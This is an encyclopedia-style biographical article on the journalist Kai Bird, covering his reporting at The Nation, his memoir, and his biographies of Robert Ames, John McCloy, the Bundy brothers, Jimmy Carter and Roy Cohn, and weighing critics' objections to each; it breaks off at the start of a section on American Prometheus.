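# Kai Bird: journalist, biographer and director of the Leon Levy Center for Biography

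## Reporting and interviews: The Nation, a memoir and the biography of Robert Ames

Kai Bird (born September 2, 1951, in Eugene, Oregon) is an American journalist and biographer. He writes mostly about the people who made US foreign and nuclear policy during the Cold War, and about the Middle East, where he spent much of his childhood as the son of a Foreign Service officer. He and the historian Martin J. Sherwin won the 2006 Pulitzer Prize for biography for *American Prometheus*, their life of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Christopher Nolan adapted the book for the film *Oppenheimer* (2023). Since January 2017 Bird has directed the Leon Levy Center for Biography at the City University of New York.

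His books, in order of publication, are:

- *The Chairman* (1992), a biography of the lawyer and banker John J. McCloy
- *The Color of Truth* (1998), on McGeorge and William Bundy, brothers who helped to make policy on Vietnam
- *Hiroshima's Shadow* (1998), an anthology on the atomic bombing, co-edited with Lawrence Lifschultz
- *American Prometheus* (2005), with Sherwin
- *Crossing Mandelbaum Gate* (2010), a memoir of his childhood and youth
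- *The Good Spy* (2014), a biography of the CIA officer Robert Ames
- *The Outlier* (2021), on Jimmy Carter's presidency
- *American Scoundrel* (2026), on the lawyer Roy Cohn, written with his wife, Susan Goldmark

The memoir and the life of Ames owe most to Bird's first trade, reporting, and to the region where he learned much of it.

### From Dacca to The Nation

Bird wanted to be a foreign correspondent before he thought of writing books. He describes his start in *Kai Bird*, a first-person profile for the Wilson Center, the Washington research institute where he held a fellowship in 2001–2002. In February 1972, aged 20, he rode with a CBS television crew from Calcutta to Dacca, the capital of newly independent Bangladesh, a few weeks after the Indo-Pakistani war ended. The local bureau chief of the news agency United Press International had to go north for a week and hired Bird to cover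 for him. Bird's first dispatch described American doctors performing abortions for Bengali women who had survived wartime rape.

He graduated from Carleton College in Minnesota the next year and went to North Yemen on a Thomas J. Watson Fellowship, which pays for a year of independent work abroad. He was the only American freelance reporter in the country, but soon learned that North American editors had little interest in freelance work from there. The *Chicago Daily News* and the *Minneapolis Tribune* took a few features. His main customer was *Sketch*, a small English-language magazine in Beirut, which paid him $50 a week for 500 words. In 1975 he earned a master's degree in journalism at Northwestern University and married Goldmark. They later spent fifteen months freelancing in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan for publications such as the *Far Eastern Economic Review*. In 1977 he had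 a stint at *Newsweek* that he calls "brief and lackluster".

Bird's first lasting job was at *The Nation*, a left-leaning American weekly. In his 2023 obituary of the magazine's editor Victor Navasky, Bird recalls that Blair Clark, an interim editor, hired him for three days a week a few months before Navasky arrived in the spring of 1978. Navasky had someone else in mind as his assistant editor but could not bring himself to dismiss Bird. Circulation was then below 20,000. Bird read unsolicited manuscripts, summarized them on index cards, and pinned other cards to a ten-foot corkboard on which Navasky planned each issue.

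Assistant editor is the better-supported title for Bird in these years, though some biographical notes call him an associate editor. His own profile uses "assistant editor", and the obituary also suggests it. A later promotion could explain the difference, but he mentions none. He was also the magazine's foreign editor, which describes much of his work there until he left in 1982.

Navasky sent Bird to the Middle East for two weeks in 1978 and to Iran in 1979, after the revolution, both times without pay. In these years he wrote long essays on Israel's invasion of southern Lebanon, the Iranian revolution and US policy in the region. In 1981 the magazine devoted a special issue to "Myths About the Middle East", which Bird traces to the ideas of Hillel Kook, a dissident Zionist he had met through Navasky. Bird spent that spring in London as guest foreign editor of the *New Statesman*.

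In 1979 Navasky printed about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, and Ford's publisher sued for copyright infringement. The magazine claimed fair use, the US legal doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission, but lost in the Supreme Court. Bird called the decision "bad law" in his obituary of Navasky.

Navasky continued to guide Bird's career for decades. He helped Bird find an agent for his first book, introduced him to Sherwin, and in 2007 persuaded him to write a 20,000-word essay on Alger Hiss, the State Department official whom a former communist had accused of spying for Moscow. Bird examined whether American codebreakers had rightly identified Hiss as the Soviet source "Ales". He finished the essay undecided, and said in 2023 that he still was.

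He is now a contributing editor. The magazine's author page, The Nation's *Kai Bird* (2010), which its staff still update, gives a fair idea of his range. In "The Enigma of Bhutan" (March 7, 2012), he asked how the country's king had escaped censure for expelling nearly a sixth of the population. In "The Case for Disengagement in the Middle East" (March 23, 2015), he urged the United States to disengage from the region. In "Not Even Nuclear War Will Stop the Fighting in Ukraine" (October 6, 2022), he supported economic and military aid to Kyiv but opposed sending American troops.

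### Crossing Mandelbaum Gate

The Mandelbaum Gate was the crossing between Jordanian-held East Jerusalem and Israeli West Jerusalem from 1949 to 1967. Bird's family moved to the city in 1956, when his father became US vice-consul there. *Between Nakba and Shoah*, Datta's review for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, retells an incident from that year in which Bird, then a small boy, heard an American heiress offer a million dollars to anyone who could solve the Arab-Israeli conflict and ran to tell his father.

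Bird said he aimed to blend his personal accounts with "some serious history", according to the Wilson Center's *Book Talk* (2010). The episodes suit that aim because public events repeatedly disrupted his family's life. The American Scholar's *Crossing Mandelbaum Gate* recounts that he passed Jordanian, UN and Israeli checkpoints on his way to school. He left East Jerusalem for Beirut during the Suez War of 1956 and Cairo for Greece during the war of 1967. In 1970, Palestinian militants hijacked and blew up an airliner on which his girlfriend had been flying. Alongside these memories, Bird tells the story of Goldmark's parents, Austrian Jews who escaped the Holocaust through the Balkans and Italy.

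The book's political argument comes from Kook, who had represented the Irgun, a Zionist armed underground, in the United States during the Second World War. Bird interviewed him in a Jaffa café in 1978. Kook wanted Israelis to separate nationality from religion. Bird builds on this idea to propose a "Hebrew republic" whose Jewish, Muslim and Christian citizens would share one nationality, alongside an Arabic-speaking Palestinian republic in the West Bank and Gaza. The two would have open borders and might one day federate. Elsewhere he endorses the Nusseibeh–Ayalon plan of 2002, under which Israel would remain a Jewish state, but he does not reconcile the two proposals.

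Most reviewers liked the memoir, *Crossing Mandelbaum Gate*. Kirkus Reviews called it "wise" and "intimate", and Neil MacFarquhar of the *New York Times*, quoted by BookBrowse, praised its portraits of overlooked people. According to Bird's website, it reached the final round for two prizes, the Dayton Literary Peace Prize and the National Book Critics Circle Award.

The Israeli historian Benny Morris attacked it at length in The New Republic. Some of his corrections are small, such as that David Ben-Gurion proclaimed Israel's independence on May 14, 1948, not May 15. Morris also faults Bird for naming the Soviet Union as the first state to recognize Israel. The United States did recognize Israel first, but only de facto, and the Soviet Union became the first to grant full legal recognition three days later.

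Other complaints are more serious. Bird writes that Israeli forces struck the Jordanian "villages" of Rahwa and Gharandal in September 1956 and killed thirty Jordanians; Morris replies that the targets were military and police forts and that all the dead were soldiers or policemen. Bird's account of the Palestinian revolt of 1936–1939 omits the Peel Commission, the British inquiry that in 1937 proposed dividing the land into a Jewish and an Arab state. He also presents the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser as open to peace in the mid-1950s, whereas Morris finds only hints through intermediaries and no negotiations. Historians disagree about Nasser's intentions, but the omission of the commission is harder to excuse because Bird is writing about chances for peace that the two sides missed. Morris attributes the faults to Bird's reliance on other people's histories, his parents' letters and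 his own memory, without any archival research.

### Robert Ames and the channel to the PLO

For *The Good Spy*, Bird again began with a childhood memory, but this time he had to find most of the evidence himself. Robert Ames was the Birds' neighbor in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the early 1960s. In a Military.com interview, *Remembering Robert Ames in 'The Good Spy'* (2014), Bird recalls Ames playing basketball with the consulate's Marines. Bird thought Ames was an ordinary diplomat until 1973, when his father told him that Ames worked for the CIA.

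Ames, born in 1934, was a steelworker's son from Philadelphia. He began learning Arabic as an army private at a listening post in Asmara, failed the Foreign Service examination and joined the CIA in 1960. Bird gave the fullest public account of Ames's career, and of his own research into it, at *The Good Spy* (2014), a Brookings Institution event in Washington.

The channel began in Beirut in 1969. American policy forbade officials to deal with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), Yasir Arafat's group of Palestinian factions. Ames had met Mustafa Zein, a young Lebanese businessman who knew Ali Hassan Salameh, later Arafat's intelligence chief. Zein arranged for Ames and Salameh to see each other at the Strand Café. Ames was to walk past, and Zein would put a hand on Salameh's shoulder to show who the American was. Salameh ignored the plan, stood up and held out his hand. The two men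 talked properly in a safe house a few days later.

Case officers normally try to turn a contact into a paid agent under the agency's control. Ames decided that Salameh would never accept this and settled for friendship. When another officer offered money in 1972, Salameh walked out. The Washington Times' *The Good Spy* (2014) puts the offer at $300,000 a month. The killing of eleven Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics that September broke off the contact. It resumed in the spring of 1973, after Ames had concluded that Salameh took no direct part in the killings. Bird weighed the evidence on both sides and thinks Ames was probably right, though the Israelis told him otherwise. During the Lebanese civil war, Salameh's men guarded the US embassy.

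On April 2, 1977, Ames met Arafat himself, without his superiors' knowledge. In his review of the biography, *The Good Spy* (American Diplomacy, 2014), the retired diplomat Don Camp quotes a letter in which Ames joked to his wife that headquarters "would go into outer space" if it found out.

The following year an officer of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, asked a senior CIA man in London whether Salameh worked for the agency. He did not, but saying so would have cleared the way for Mossad to kill him. The CIA gave no answer, over Ames's objections. A Mossad team killed Salameh with a car bomb in Beirut on January 22, 1979.

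By then Ames was moving from espionage to analysis, first as the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia and then as head of the CIA's analytic office for the region. On April 18, 1983, during Ames's first visit to Beirut in more than four years, a suicide bomber drove a truck into the US embassy. The explosion killed 63 people, including Ames, seven other CIA officers and 46 Lebanese civilians. Bird found no sign that the attackers knew Ames was there. He had arrived only the day before, after a last-minute decision to visit Beirut before Tel Aviv.

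### How Bird researched a secret career

Bird worked on the book for four years. He expected to write only about the bombing, because he doubted that anyone would talk about Ames's work or that he could learn enough about the man. Two collections of letters changed his mind. He emailed Ames's widow, Yvonne, under the subject line "Dhahran Memories". She thought there might be some letters in a suitcase in her daughter's attic, and after six months of gentle reminders she found 150 handwritten pages. In them Ames alluded to his work as well as his family. Yvonne checked the letters for anything salacious before she sent Bird copies. The second collection was Zein's correspondence with Ames, which Zein had kept.

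The CIA did not help Bird. He spent an hour with its public affairs chief, George Little, and asked for a session with an in-house historian to check dates and job titles, and perhaps for the release of a few old reports. "They never said no, but I got nothing," he says in Publishers Weekly's *Man in the Middle* (2014). Bird turned to retired officers, each of whom referred him to the next. He interviewed more than forty former intelligence officers, including four from Mossad, and promised them all anonymity. Once he had a full draft, he checked quotations with them and asked each to reconsider. About fifteen agreed to be named.

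Zein was Bird's most important witness. Former colleagues of Ames doubted that Bird could find Zein, until someone gave him a mobile number in the Middle East. Bird interviewed Zein for more than sixty hours and also quotes heavily from his unpublished memoir. At the Brookings Institution, Bird called Zein a "fabulous story teller" and said that he therefore used only those parts of Zein's account that he could find in a second source.

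Bird's account is well supported where a letter from the time agrees with several former colleagues, as on the friendship with Salameh. Retired officers can also explain things that seldom appear in files, such as why some of Ames's bosses thought him too bookish and a poor recruiter. They are less reliable on what presidents did with his reports, or on operations that another country's service ran, and they were speaking about a dead friend thirty years later. Paul Pillar, who did some work for Ames and later held the same national intelligence post, warns in The National Interest's *The Secret Life of Robert Ames* that readers who took no part in these operations, himself included, cannot check the account independently. Footnotes to unnamed officers do not help them check it. Bird told the Brookings audience that there were "enormous gaps" in his knowledge. He had found only a few papers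 by Ames or with his name on them in the National Archives and the Reagan Library, and he expected someone else to tell the story again in twenty years.

### The road to Oslo

Bird opens the biography on the day in 1993 when Arafat and the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, shook hands on the White House lawn. In the Oslo accords, Israel and the PLO had agreed on a first stage of Palestinian self-government. Frank Anderson, who ran the CIA's clandestine work in the region, learned that nobody from the agency would attend the ceremony, and took a group of officers to Ames's grave at Arlington instead. Bird reports that Ames was credited within the CIA with planting the seeds of the peace process. He had got Palestinians and Americans talking, and through Salameh had pressed Arafat to consider a two-state political settlement.

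Steven Simon, a former Middle East director at the National Security Council, rejects most of this in *Dangerous Liaison*, published in The American Scholar. He points out that Bird places Ames in important meetings but has no documents showing what he argued there, and that anyone with Ames's job title would have attended routinely. Simon argues that presidents and their closest aides, rather than officials of Ames's rank, make policy on Israel and the Palestinians. He also argues that if Washington had valued the channel highly, it would have asked Israel to spare Salameh, and he notes that the Oslo talks began between Israelis and Palestinians without American knowledge. Simon also finds that Bird, who tried to empathize with both sides in his memoir, takes one side in the biography.

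Simon is persuasive on Oslo but plays down Ames too much. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, wrote in his memoir that Ames was among the first people he telephoned on the day he took office in 1982. Ames then joined the small group that drafted Reagan's peace plan of September 1, 1982. Shultz had no need to flatter a junior colleague, and his account is independent of Bird's interviews. The evidence for the 1970s is thinner. Bird infers from the papers of Richard Helms, then the CIA's director, that Helms told Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger about Salameh. Pillar thinks the inference is sound, and credits Bird with leaving open how closely Nixon listened.

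Some of Bird's remarks in interviews go further than this evidence. He told Publishers Weekly that the contacts with the PLO "undoubtedly paved the way" for the Camp David accords of 1978, but Carter negotiated those with Egypt and Israel, and no Palestinian took part. In the same interview he said it was easy to argue that the failure of Reagan's plan had led indirectly to the attacks of September 11, 2001. He offered no evidence there for either link. The letters and Shultz's memoir support a smaller claim, that Ames opened a channel to the PLO when his government had none, maintained it for a decade, and later had influence with a secretary of state.

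### Who bombed the embassy

Bird concludes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards directed the attack, with Syrian help, through Lebanese Shia militants who later formed Hezbollah. Many earlier writers had blamed one of those militants, Imad Mughniyeh. Bird accepts that he may have taken part but doubts that a 20-year-old former bodyguard could have organized a 2,000-pound truck bombing alone. Investigators traced the explosive to a factory in Iran. In a suit by survivors and relatives, a federal court in Washington also found Iran responsible and awarded Ames's family $38 million. That judgment is weaker evidence than a contested verdict would be, because Iran never appeared to defend itself.

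Bird then goes further than the court by naming an individual, Ali Reza Asgari. He had looked for Iranian intelligence officers whom Tehran sent to Lebanon in 1982 and picked out Asgari. Another source told him that Asgari had been the operational officer for the bombing. Bird also cites intercepted communications, which he says emerged in the court cases, about meetings in Damascus that allegedly included Asgari and Mughniyeh. According to the Military.com interviewer, Zein, who had made several trips to Damascus to investigate the attack, helped identify the mastermind. Asgari later became Iran's deputy defense minister. HaghighatNejad (2014), in *The Case of the Missing General*, summarizes Bird's most dramatic claim, that President George W. Bush granted Asgari asylum in 2007.

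Camp treated the identification as settled and Asgari's guilt as fact. He also noted that Bird could get no one in the US government to discuss the decision to resettle Asgari, on or off the record, and one CIA veteran said only, "It happens."

Ten years later two journalists at Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster in London, challenged the identification. Alavi and Ghafouri (2024), in *Missing IRGC General Alive and Living In US*, report that Asgari spent most of the 1980s in Iran's Kurdistan province and went to Lebanon only in 1988. This contradicts Bird, who told an audience at Brookings that Asgari had spent the whole decade in Lebanon. They also name Ahmad Kan'ani Moghaddam as the Guards' commander in Lebanon at the time of the embassy bombing, and list *The Good Spy* among several publications that they say wrongly gave Asgari that post. Their list of commanders does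 not by itself refute Bird, who at Brookings described Asgari as an intelligence officer, not the commander. Alavi and Ghafouri also rely on anonymous sources, but they supply dates, postings and the names of other commanders that later researchers can test. On present evidence Asgari's part in the bombing is unproven and rather doubtful, but the broader case against Iran does not depend on him.

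The two accounts agree on the asylum. Three American intelligence sources and a European diplomat told Alavi and Ghafouri that Asgari was living in the United States under a new name. Hettena (2024) reports in *New in SpyWeek* that the CIA "firmly denies" having settled him there.

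## Official and private papers: McCloy, the Bundys, Carter and Cohn

Unlike Robert Ames, Bird's first subject, John J. McCloy, left so large a trail in the archives that a two-year project took Bird ten.

### McCloy and the establishment

Bird was 30 when he decided to write about McCloy, and he planned a short, journalistic account of a man who used his power behind the scenes. Then, according to his Wilson Center profile, he caught "a severe case of biographer's disease". He went through papers in what he calls the "dungeon" of the diplomat Averell Harriman, read thousands of pages of government documents on the Cold War and spent months in presidential libraries. In The Bookseller's *A revelatory biography of Roy Cohn, by Kai Bird with Susan Goldmark* (2026), Bird said he had begun the McCloy book with his best friend as co-author, and that the work "destroyed" the friendship. *The Chairman*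 came out under Bird's name alone in 1992. It was about 800 pages long and was out of print two years later.

McCloy (1895–1989) grew up in Philadelphia, where his widowed mother worked as a hairdresser for society women. He became a Wall Street lawyer and then assistant secretary of war under Henry Stimson. He was later president of the World Bank and US high commissioner for Germany, and he chaired the Chase Manhattan Bank, the Ford Foundation and the Council on Foreign Relations.

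Bird uses McCloy's career to describe the establishment, his term for the small circle of lawyers, bankers and officials who shaped US foreign policy after 1940, whether or not they held office. The book's title comes from a 1962 spoof for *Esquire* in which, according to a review on Kai Bird's website, the journalist Richard Rovere quoted the economist John Kenneth Galbraith as naming McCloy chairman of the establishment. Bird argues that families such as the Rockefellers never treated McCloy as an equal but needed his legal skill to protect their wealth and position. The Los Angeles Times' *The Real McCloy* (1992) quotes Bird's description of him as "the country's first national-security manager", a man who put security ahead of civil liberties when the two conflicted.

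### Internment, Auschwitz and clemency

McCloy came to the War Department with a reputation as an expert on sabotage. He had spent years proving that German agents caused the Black Tom explosion of 1916, which destroyed a munitions terminal in New York Harbor. A review in The New York Review of Books (October 1992), based mainly on Bird's research, describes what followed. After Pearl Harbor, army officers told McCloy that Japanese Americans on the West Coast were a danger. The Justice Department disagreed, and FBI director J. Edgar Hoover accused the army's intelligence staff on the coast of "hysteria and lack of judgment". McCloy did not ask the army for hard evidence. He proposed that it declare military zones, exclude everyone from them, and then license the people it trusted to return. President Franklin Roosevelt approved, and the army removed more than 100,000 people, most of them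 US citizens.

Bird concludes that McCloy was responsible for the internment "more than any other official". Francis Biddle, attorney general at the time of the internment, spread the blame more widely in his memoirs. He thought Roosevelt would have dropped the plan if Stimson had opposed it, and regretted having dealt almost entirely with McCloy. McCloy told a federal commission in 1981 that he had run "a relocation program and not an internment". He also denied calling the Constitution "just a scrap of paper", a remark Bird quotes. McCloy was 86 when he testified, and the wartime records are a better guide to what he did than his testimony.

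Bird's second charge concerns McCloy's response in 1944, when Jewish organizations asked the War Department to bomb Auschwitz and the railways leading to it. McCloy replied that this would divert "considerable air support", but American bombers based in Italy were already flying over the camp, and late that summer a few bombs fell on part of the complex. Bird thinks McCloy was probably the only man in the department with both the power and the competence to make rescue a military priority. He calls McCloy's conduct "benign obstruction" and describes his mistake as one of omission.

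Bird also estimates that bombing the gas chambers would have saved about 100,000 Hungarian Jews. That figure is much less certain than his account of McCloy's refusal. It depends on high-altitude bombers being able to hit a few buildings in time, and on the SS, which had already shot Jews in enormous numbers, not finding another way to kill.

The evidence against McCloy is strongest on clemency. When McCloy reached Germany in 1949, General Lucius Clay had already reviewed and confirmed most of the sentences American judges had passed in the later Nuremberg trials. McCloy still appointed a new board, which heard some fifty defense lawyers over six weeks but no prosecutors, and did not re-examine the trial evidence. The board recommended lighter sentences for 77 of 93 prisoners. McCloy rejected nearly half its recommendations, some as too lenient and others as too harsh, and upheld five of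 the fifteen remaining death sentences.

McCloy also freed Alfried Krupp, whose arms firm had used slave labor, and gave him back his property. He argued that Krupp had merely taken his father's place in the dock. Telford Taylor, the chief American prosecutor, answered in June 1951 that Krupp had been the dominant figure in the company by the early 1940s. Krupp himself had supplied evidence against McCloy's view when he wrote, in a plea for his colleagues quoted in Tablet's *American Clemency for Nazi War Criminals*, that they had always been subordinate to "my Father or myself". Bird concludes that McCloy "suspended his good judgment" when he dealt with a rich and well-connected man. Many critics at the time suspected a bargain to win German support for rearmament. McCloy denied it, and no one has produced a document that proves it.

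Reviewers disagreed about whether Bird had been too kind to McCloy. The Los Angeles Times reviewer thought McCloy "something of a fraud" and could not accept Bird's description of the man's antisemitism as "passive". But Bird had grounds for restraint, since after the war McCloy worked hard for displaced Jews and helped persuade West Germany to pay compensation to Israel. Kirkus Reviews (1992) praised the book's balance and regretted only that it contained so little about McCloy's private life.

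A reviewer in The New York Review of Books raised a more basic objection, that there was no establishment for McCloy to chair. In Britain, where the term originated, it meant people who mattered more than ministers. The reviewer argued that American presidents made foreign policy themselves and often preferred advisers from outside the eastern elite, as Roosevelt did with Harry Hopkins, a social worker. McCloy had called himself "just a leg man", and the reviewer thought Bird's evidence showed he was right.

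Bird's looser definition holds up against part of this criticism. Roosevelt told Stimson to do what he thought best about the Japanese Americans, and Stimson left much of the matter to McCloy, so an assistant secretary could in practice decide a major question. But McCloy held office then, and it is harder for Bird to show that he had comparable power as a private citizen. McCloy wanted to be secretary of state, and both Eisenhower and Kennedy chose someone else.

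### The Bundys' doubts about Vietnam

Stimson also links Bird's first book to his second, because Harvey Bundy, the father of McGeorge and William, had been one of Stimson's assistants. McGeorge Bundy (1919–1996) became a Harvard dean at 34 and Kennedy's national security adviser at 41, stayed on under Lyndon Johnson, and then ran the Ford Foundation. William (1917–2000) held senior posts in the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department before editing the journal *Foreign Affairs*.

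Bird first saw McGeorge Bundy at Carleton College in 1972, when McGeorge was still more or less defending the Vietnam War. Danner (1999) wrote in *Members of the Club*, a review for the *New York Times*, that McGeorge's refusal to "confess" seems to have galled Bird. Bird spent seven years on *The Color of Truth*, using government documents that included some recently declassified papers. The title comes from McGeorge's remark in a speech on Vietnam that gray is the color of truth.

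Most Americans believed that Johnson's advisers had stumbled into the Vietnam War through arrogance and ignorance. In *Vietnam Syndrome Continues*, an opinion article, Bird wrote that new evidence showed something "far more painful". He argues that both Bundy brothers had deep doubts about the war earlier than most historians had thought, but promoted it anyway. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Color of Truth*, they recognized early in Kennedy's presidency that an American war would be folly.

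The clearest documents are from 1964 and 1965. In October 1964 William drafted a long paper that questioned whether losing South Vietnam would bring down its neighbors and considered how the United States might live with the loss. His superiors disliked the paper, and he dropped the argument. In February 1965 McGeorge recommended sustained bombing of North Vietnam, though he put the chance of success between 25 and 75 percent. He told Johnson that the bombing would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would weaken the charge that the United States had not done all it could. That June he called a Pentagon plan for a much larger force "rash to the point of folly", but within weeks he supported the escalation that Johnson ordered.

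These papers show that the brothers doubted the war could be won, but not that they opposed it. They also fit Bird's explanation of why neither man publicly broke with the policy. The Bundys belonged to the anticommunist liberal center of American politics, and Bird thinks they feared they would lose its support if the United States retreated from Vietnam. McGeorge's February memorandum is direct evidence of this kind of calculation, since it shows his concern about criticism at home as well as abroad.

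Bird is more cautious about what Kennedy would have done had he lived. In Bird and Pfaff, an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he cites an aide's recollection that Kennedy, the day before his assassination, wanted a "complete and very profound review" of the American role in Vietnam. Bird thinks this sounds like Kennedy, but notes that the aide first told the story in 1971.

The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. wrote of *The Color of Truth* that "fair-minded scholarship triumphed over evident political disapproval", a line Bird quotes in his Wilson Center profile. Schlesinger's approval counts for more than most because he had served in Kennedy's White House, was close to the Bundys, and had popularized the phrase "the vital center" for the politics that Bird was criticizing. Claude Marx complained in the *Chicago Tribune* that Bird too often repeated old liberal arguments,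 but this overlooks how far Bird departs from the usual liberal account, in which clever men failed to see what they were doing. Danner thought that the book was really about Vietnam, despite its form as a biography. Danner also found William less vivid than his brother, which is a fair criticism. Elias (2026), in *Who Let Roy Cohn Off the Hook?*, suggests that the book may be Bird's best work.

### Carter and the hostages

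Jimmy Carter (1924–2024) was a naval officer, peanut farmer and governor of Georgia before serving as president from 1977 to 1981. He lost 44 states to Ronald Reagan in 1980 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2002, largely for his work after he left office.

In 2015 Crown signed Bird to write about Carter's years in the White House. For *The Outlier* (2021) he used the administration's records, including newly declassified papers, and interviewed Carter and many of his aides. Bird argues that Americans are wrong to remember Carter as a good man but a poor president. Carter negotiated peace between Egypt and Israel, won ratification of the treaties that returned the Panama Canal to Panama, made human rights a part of foreign policy, and deregulated the airlines. He often did what he thought right without much regard for the political consequences, which is one sense in which Bird calls him an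 outlier. Bird's case is strong on legislation and diplomacy but weaker on the economy and Iran, which did the most to defeat Carter.

In 1979 McCloy joined Henry Kissinger and David Rockefeller, the chairman of Chase Manhattan, in pressing Carter to admit the exiled Shah of Iran. Carter resisted for months but gave way when he learned that the Shah had cancer. He asked his advisers what they would tell him to do if Iranians overran the embassy and took hostages. Militants seized the embassy and took hostages on November 4, 1979. Iran held 52 of the Americans for 444 days and released them on January 20, 1981, minutes after Reagan took office.

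The timing led some people to suspect that Reagan's campaign had secretly asked Iran to wait. In the best-known version, the campaign's manager, William Casey, met an Iranian cleric in Madrid in late July 1980 and offered a better deal after the election. A bipartisan House task force led by the Democrat Lee Hamilton reported in January 1993 that it had found "no credible evidence" of such a deal. It concluded that Casey spent the weekend of the alleged meeting at a private camp in California before going to a conference in London.

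Bird believes that Casey did go to Madrid. His main evidence is a November 1991 memorandum by a lawyer in George H. W. Bush's White House, who recorded that the State Department knew of a cable from the Madrid embassy saying Casey was in town "for purposes unknown". The White House never gave the memorandum to the task force, and the journalist Robert Parry found it two decades later. Hamilton said afterwards that the investigators should have had it. The memorandum seriously weakens their finding about Casey's movements, but it is a second-hand report of a cable, and the line about Casey does not give the date of his visit or name anyone he met.

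A new witness, former Texas lieutenant governor Ben Barnes, came forward in March 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he had toured the Middle East in the summer of 1980 with John Connally, a former Texas governor who wanted a post under Reagan. Barnes said Connally asked one Arab leader after another to tell Iran it would do better to wait for Reagan, and later reported to Casey at an airport in Dallas. Records confirm the trip, and several people said Barnes had told them the story years earlier. But Barnes had no notes of the conversations and did not know whether any message reached Tehran.

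In May 2023 Bird published an article in *The New Republic* with Jonathan Alter, another biographer of Carter, and two former Carter aides, Gary Sick and Stuart Eizenstat. They called the matter "all but settled". Their title asserts that the campaign *delayed* the release, which goes beyond their evidence. Barnes and the Madrid memorandum make it fairly likely that people working to elect Reagan tried to interfere. Showing that they succeeded would take good evidence from Iran, where leaders had their own reasons to humiliate Carter and were also bargaining over frozen assets. Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, Iran's president at the time, later said that his rivals had made a deal with the Republicans, but by then they had driven him into exile. The House inquiry's conclusion now needs qualification, though no one has proved the opposite.

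### Roy Cohn and Donald Trump

In his early twenties, Roy Cohn (1927–1986) helped prosecute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for espionage. At 26 he became chief counsel for Senator Joseph McCarthy's investigations of alleged communists. He then practiced law in New York for mobsters, politicians and celebrities, escaped conviction in several criminal cases against him, and lost his license weeks before he died of AIDS.

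Cohn had appeared in Bird's earlier biographies as a minor, unpleasant figure. Bird changed his mind about Cohn's importance after Donald Trump's rise. He realized that the establishment he had been writing about for forty years "is gone", as he says in WNYC's *Kai Bird on Roy Cohn, a Founding Father of Donald Trump’s America* (2026). He began *American Scoundrel* in 2022, when publishers showed little interest, and finished it in three years with Goldmark as chief researcher.

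Cohn left almost no papers, so Bird and Goldmark had to rely largely on other people's records. They read 10,000 pages of FBI files, and Goldmark spent four months on old gossip columns in the *New York Post*. According to Kirkus Reviews (2026), journalists who had covered Cohn shared transcripts and recordings. Bird and Goldmark also interviewed a man who says Cohn was one of the people who abused him when he was trafficked as a teenager. Trump gave Bird four telephone interviews of about ten minutes each. In *The Friendship That Created Donald Trump* (Cillizza, 2026), Bird says that Trump still admires and misses Cohn.

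According to the book, Cohn taught Trump to deny, delay and countersue, never to admit defeat, and to avoid paying bills or leaving a paper trail. Gross (2026), in *'American Scoundrel' traces Roy Cohn's playbook from McCarthyism to Trump*, gives much the same list. Bird's best example is the case that brought the two men together. In 1973 the federal government sued Trump and his father, Fred, for refusing to rent apartments to Black applicants. Di Caro (2026) recounts in *The Age of Cohn* that Cohn countersued for $100 million, announced this at a press conference in the New York Hilton, and falsely accused a government lawyer in court of threatening witnesses in 4 a.m. phone calls. A judge threw out the countersuit. After nearly two years the Trumps settled. They admitted no guilt but agreed to advertise apartments in Black-owned newspapers, and Cohn and Trump declared victory.

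Bird concludes that Trump learned to value "the court of public opinion" above courts of law. Much of the episode took place in court or before reporters, so the evidence for it does not depend on the memories of Cohn's friends. The episode does not show how Trump would have behaved without Cohn, but Trump's praise for Cohn makes Bird's account of the influence easy to believe.

Most critics admired the book. Levin (2026), in *He was a privileged Jewish kid from NYC's Upper East Side*, calls it "magisterial", and Glancy (2026), in *Give Me the Judge*, calls it "extraordinary". Marc Fisher, co-author of an earlier biography of Trump, makes the most serious criticism of Bird's evidence in Moment's *The Ruffian Who Taught Trump How It’s Done* (2026). Fisher values the FBI files and the material on Cohn's payments to judges and legislators. But he objects that Bird takes many stories about Cohn's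 sex life at face value, including one about an orgy with J. Edgar Hoover at the Plaza Hotel, and relies too heavily on talk from Cohn's associates. Bird concedes that such talk is not solid fact. If he had applied the second-source rule he used for Zein in *The Good Spy*, the book would have been shorter and less open to this objection.

Reviewers also differ over how much Cohn's politics mattered. Di Caro welcomes a portrait in which ideology counts for less than money, sex and power. A reviewer quoted in Book Marks' *American Scoundrel* argues, in effect, that a Cohn who is simply an "unbounded narcissist" explains too little about the right-wing politics of his time. Fisher's figures support the second view. Cohn pushed some 800 people out of federal jobs for alleged homosexuality, and could not have done so without politicians and officials who wanted them gone for their own reasons.

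## American Prometheus, written with Martin Sherwin

Bird's partnership with Martin Sherwin grew out of a dispute over a museum exhibit. For the fiftieth anniversary of the end of World War II, the Smithsonian Institution planned to show the *Enola Gay*, the plane that bombed Hiroshima, with an account of the decision to use the bomb and its effects on the city. Veterans' groups and members of Congress thought the exhibit's script was too sympathetic to Japan. The Smithsonian dropped the script in January 1995 and later displayed part of the plane with little comment. On the Barnes & Noble podcast *Poured Over*, Bird called this censorship for political reasons and said the dispute had brought him and Sherwin closer together. *Hiroshima's Shadow*, the anthology he and Lifschultz published in 1998, covers the bombing and the exhibit and includes essays by Sherwin.

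Bird thinks that Japan was essentially defeated by August 1945, and that President Truman could have sought its surrender by other means, above all by promising that it could keep its emperor. Other historians agree that Japan had lost the war but deny that it was ready to surrender. Richard Frank argues in *Downfall* (1999) that the Japanese government had never agreed on terms it would accept, and that its army was massing troops to meet an invasion. Even after the second bomb and the Soviet declaration of war, Japan's six-man war council split evenly over whether to demand anything beyond keeping the emperor. That split is strong evidence for Frank's view, but it does not show that an earlier promise about the emperor would have failed, because Truman never made one.

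### Twenty-five years of work

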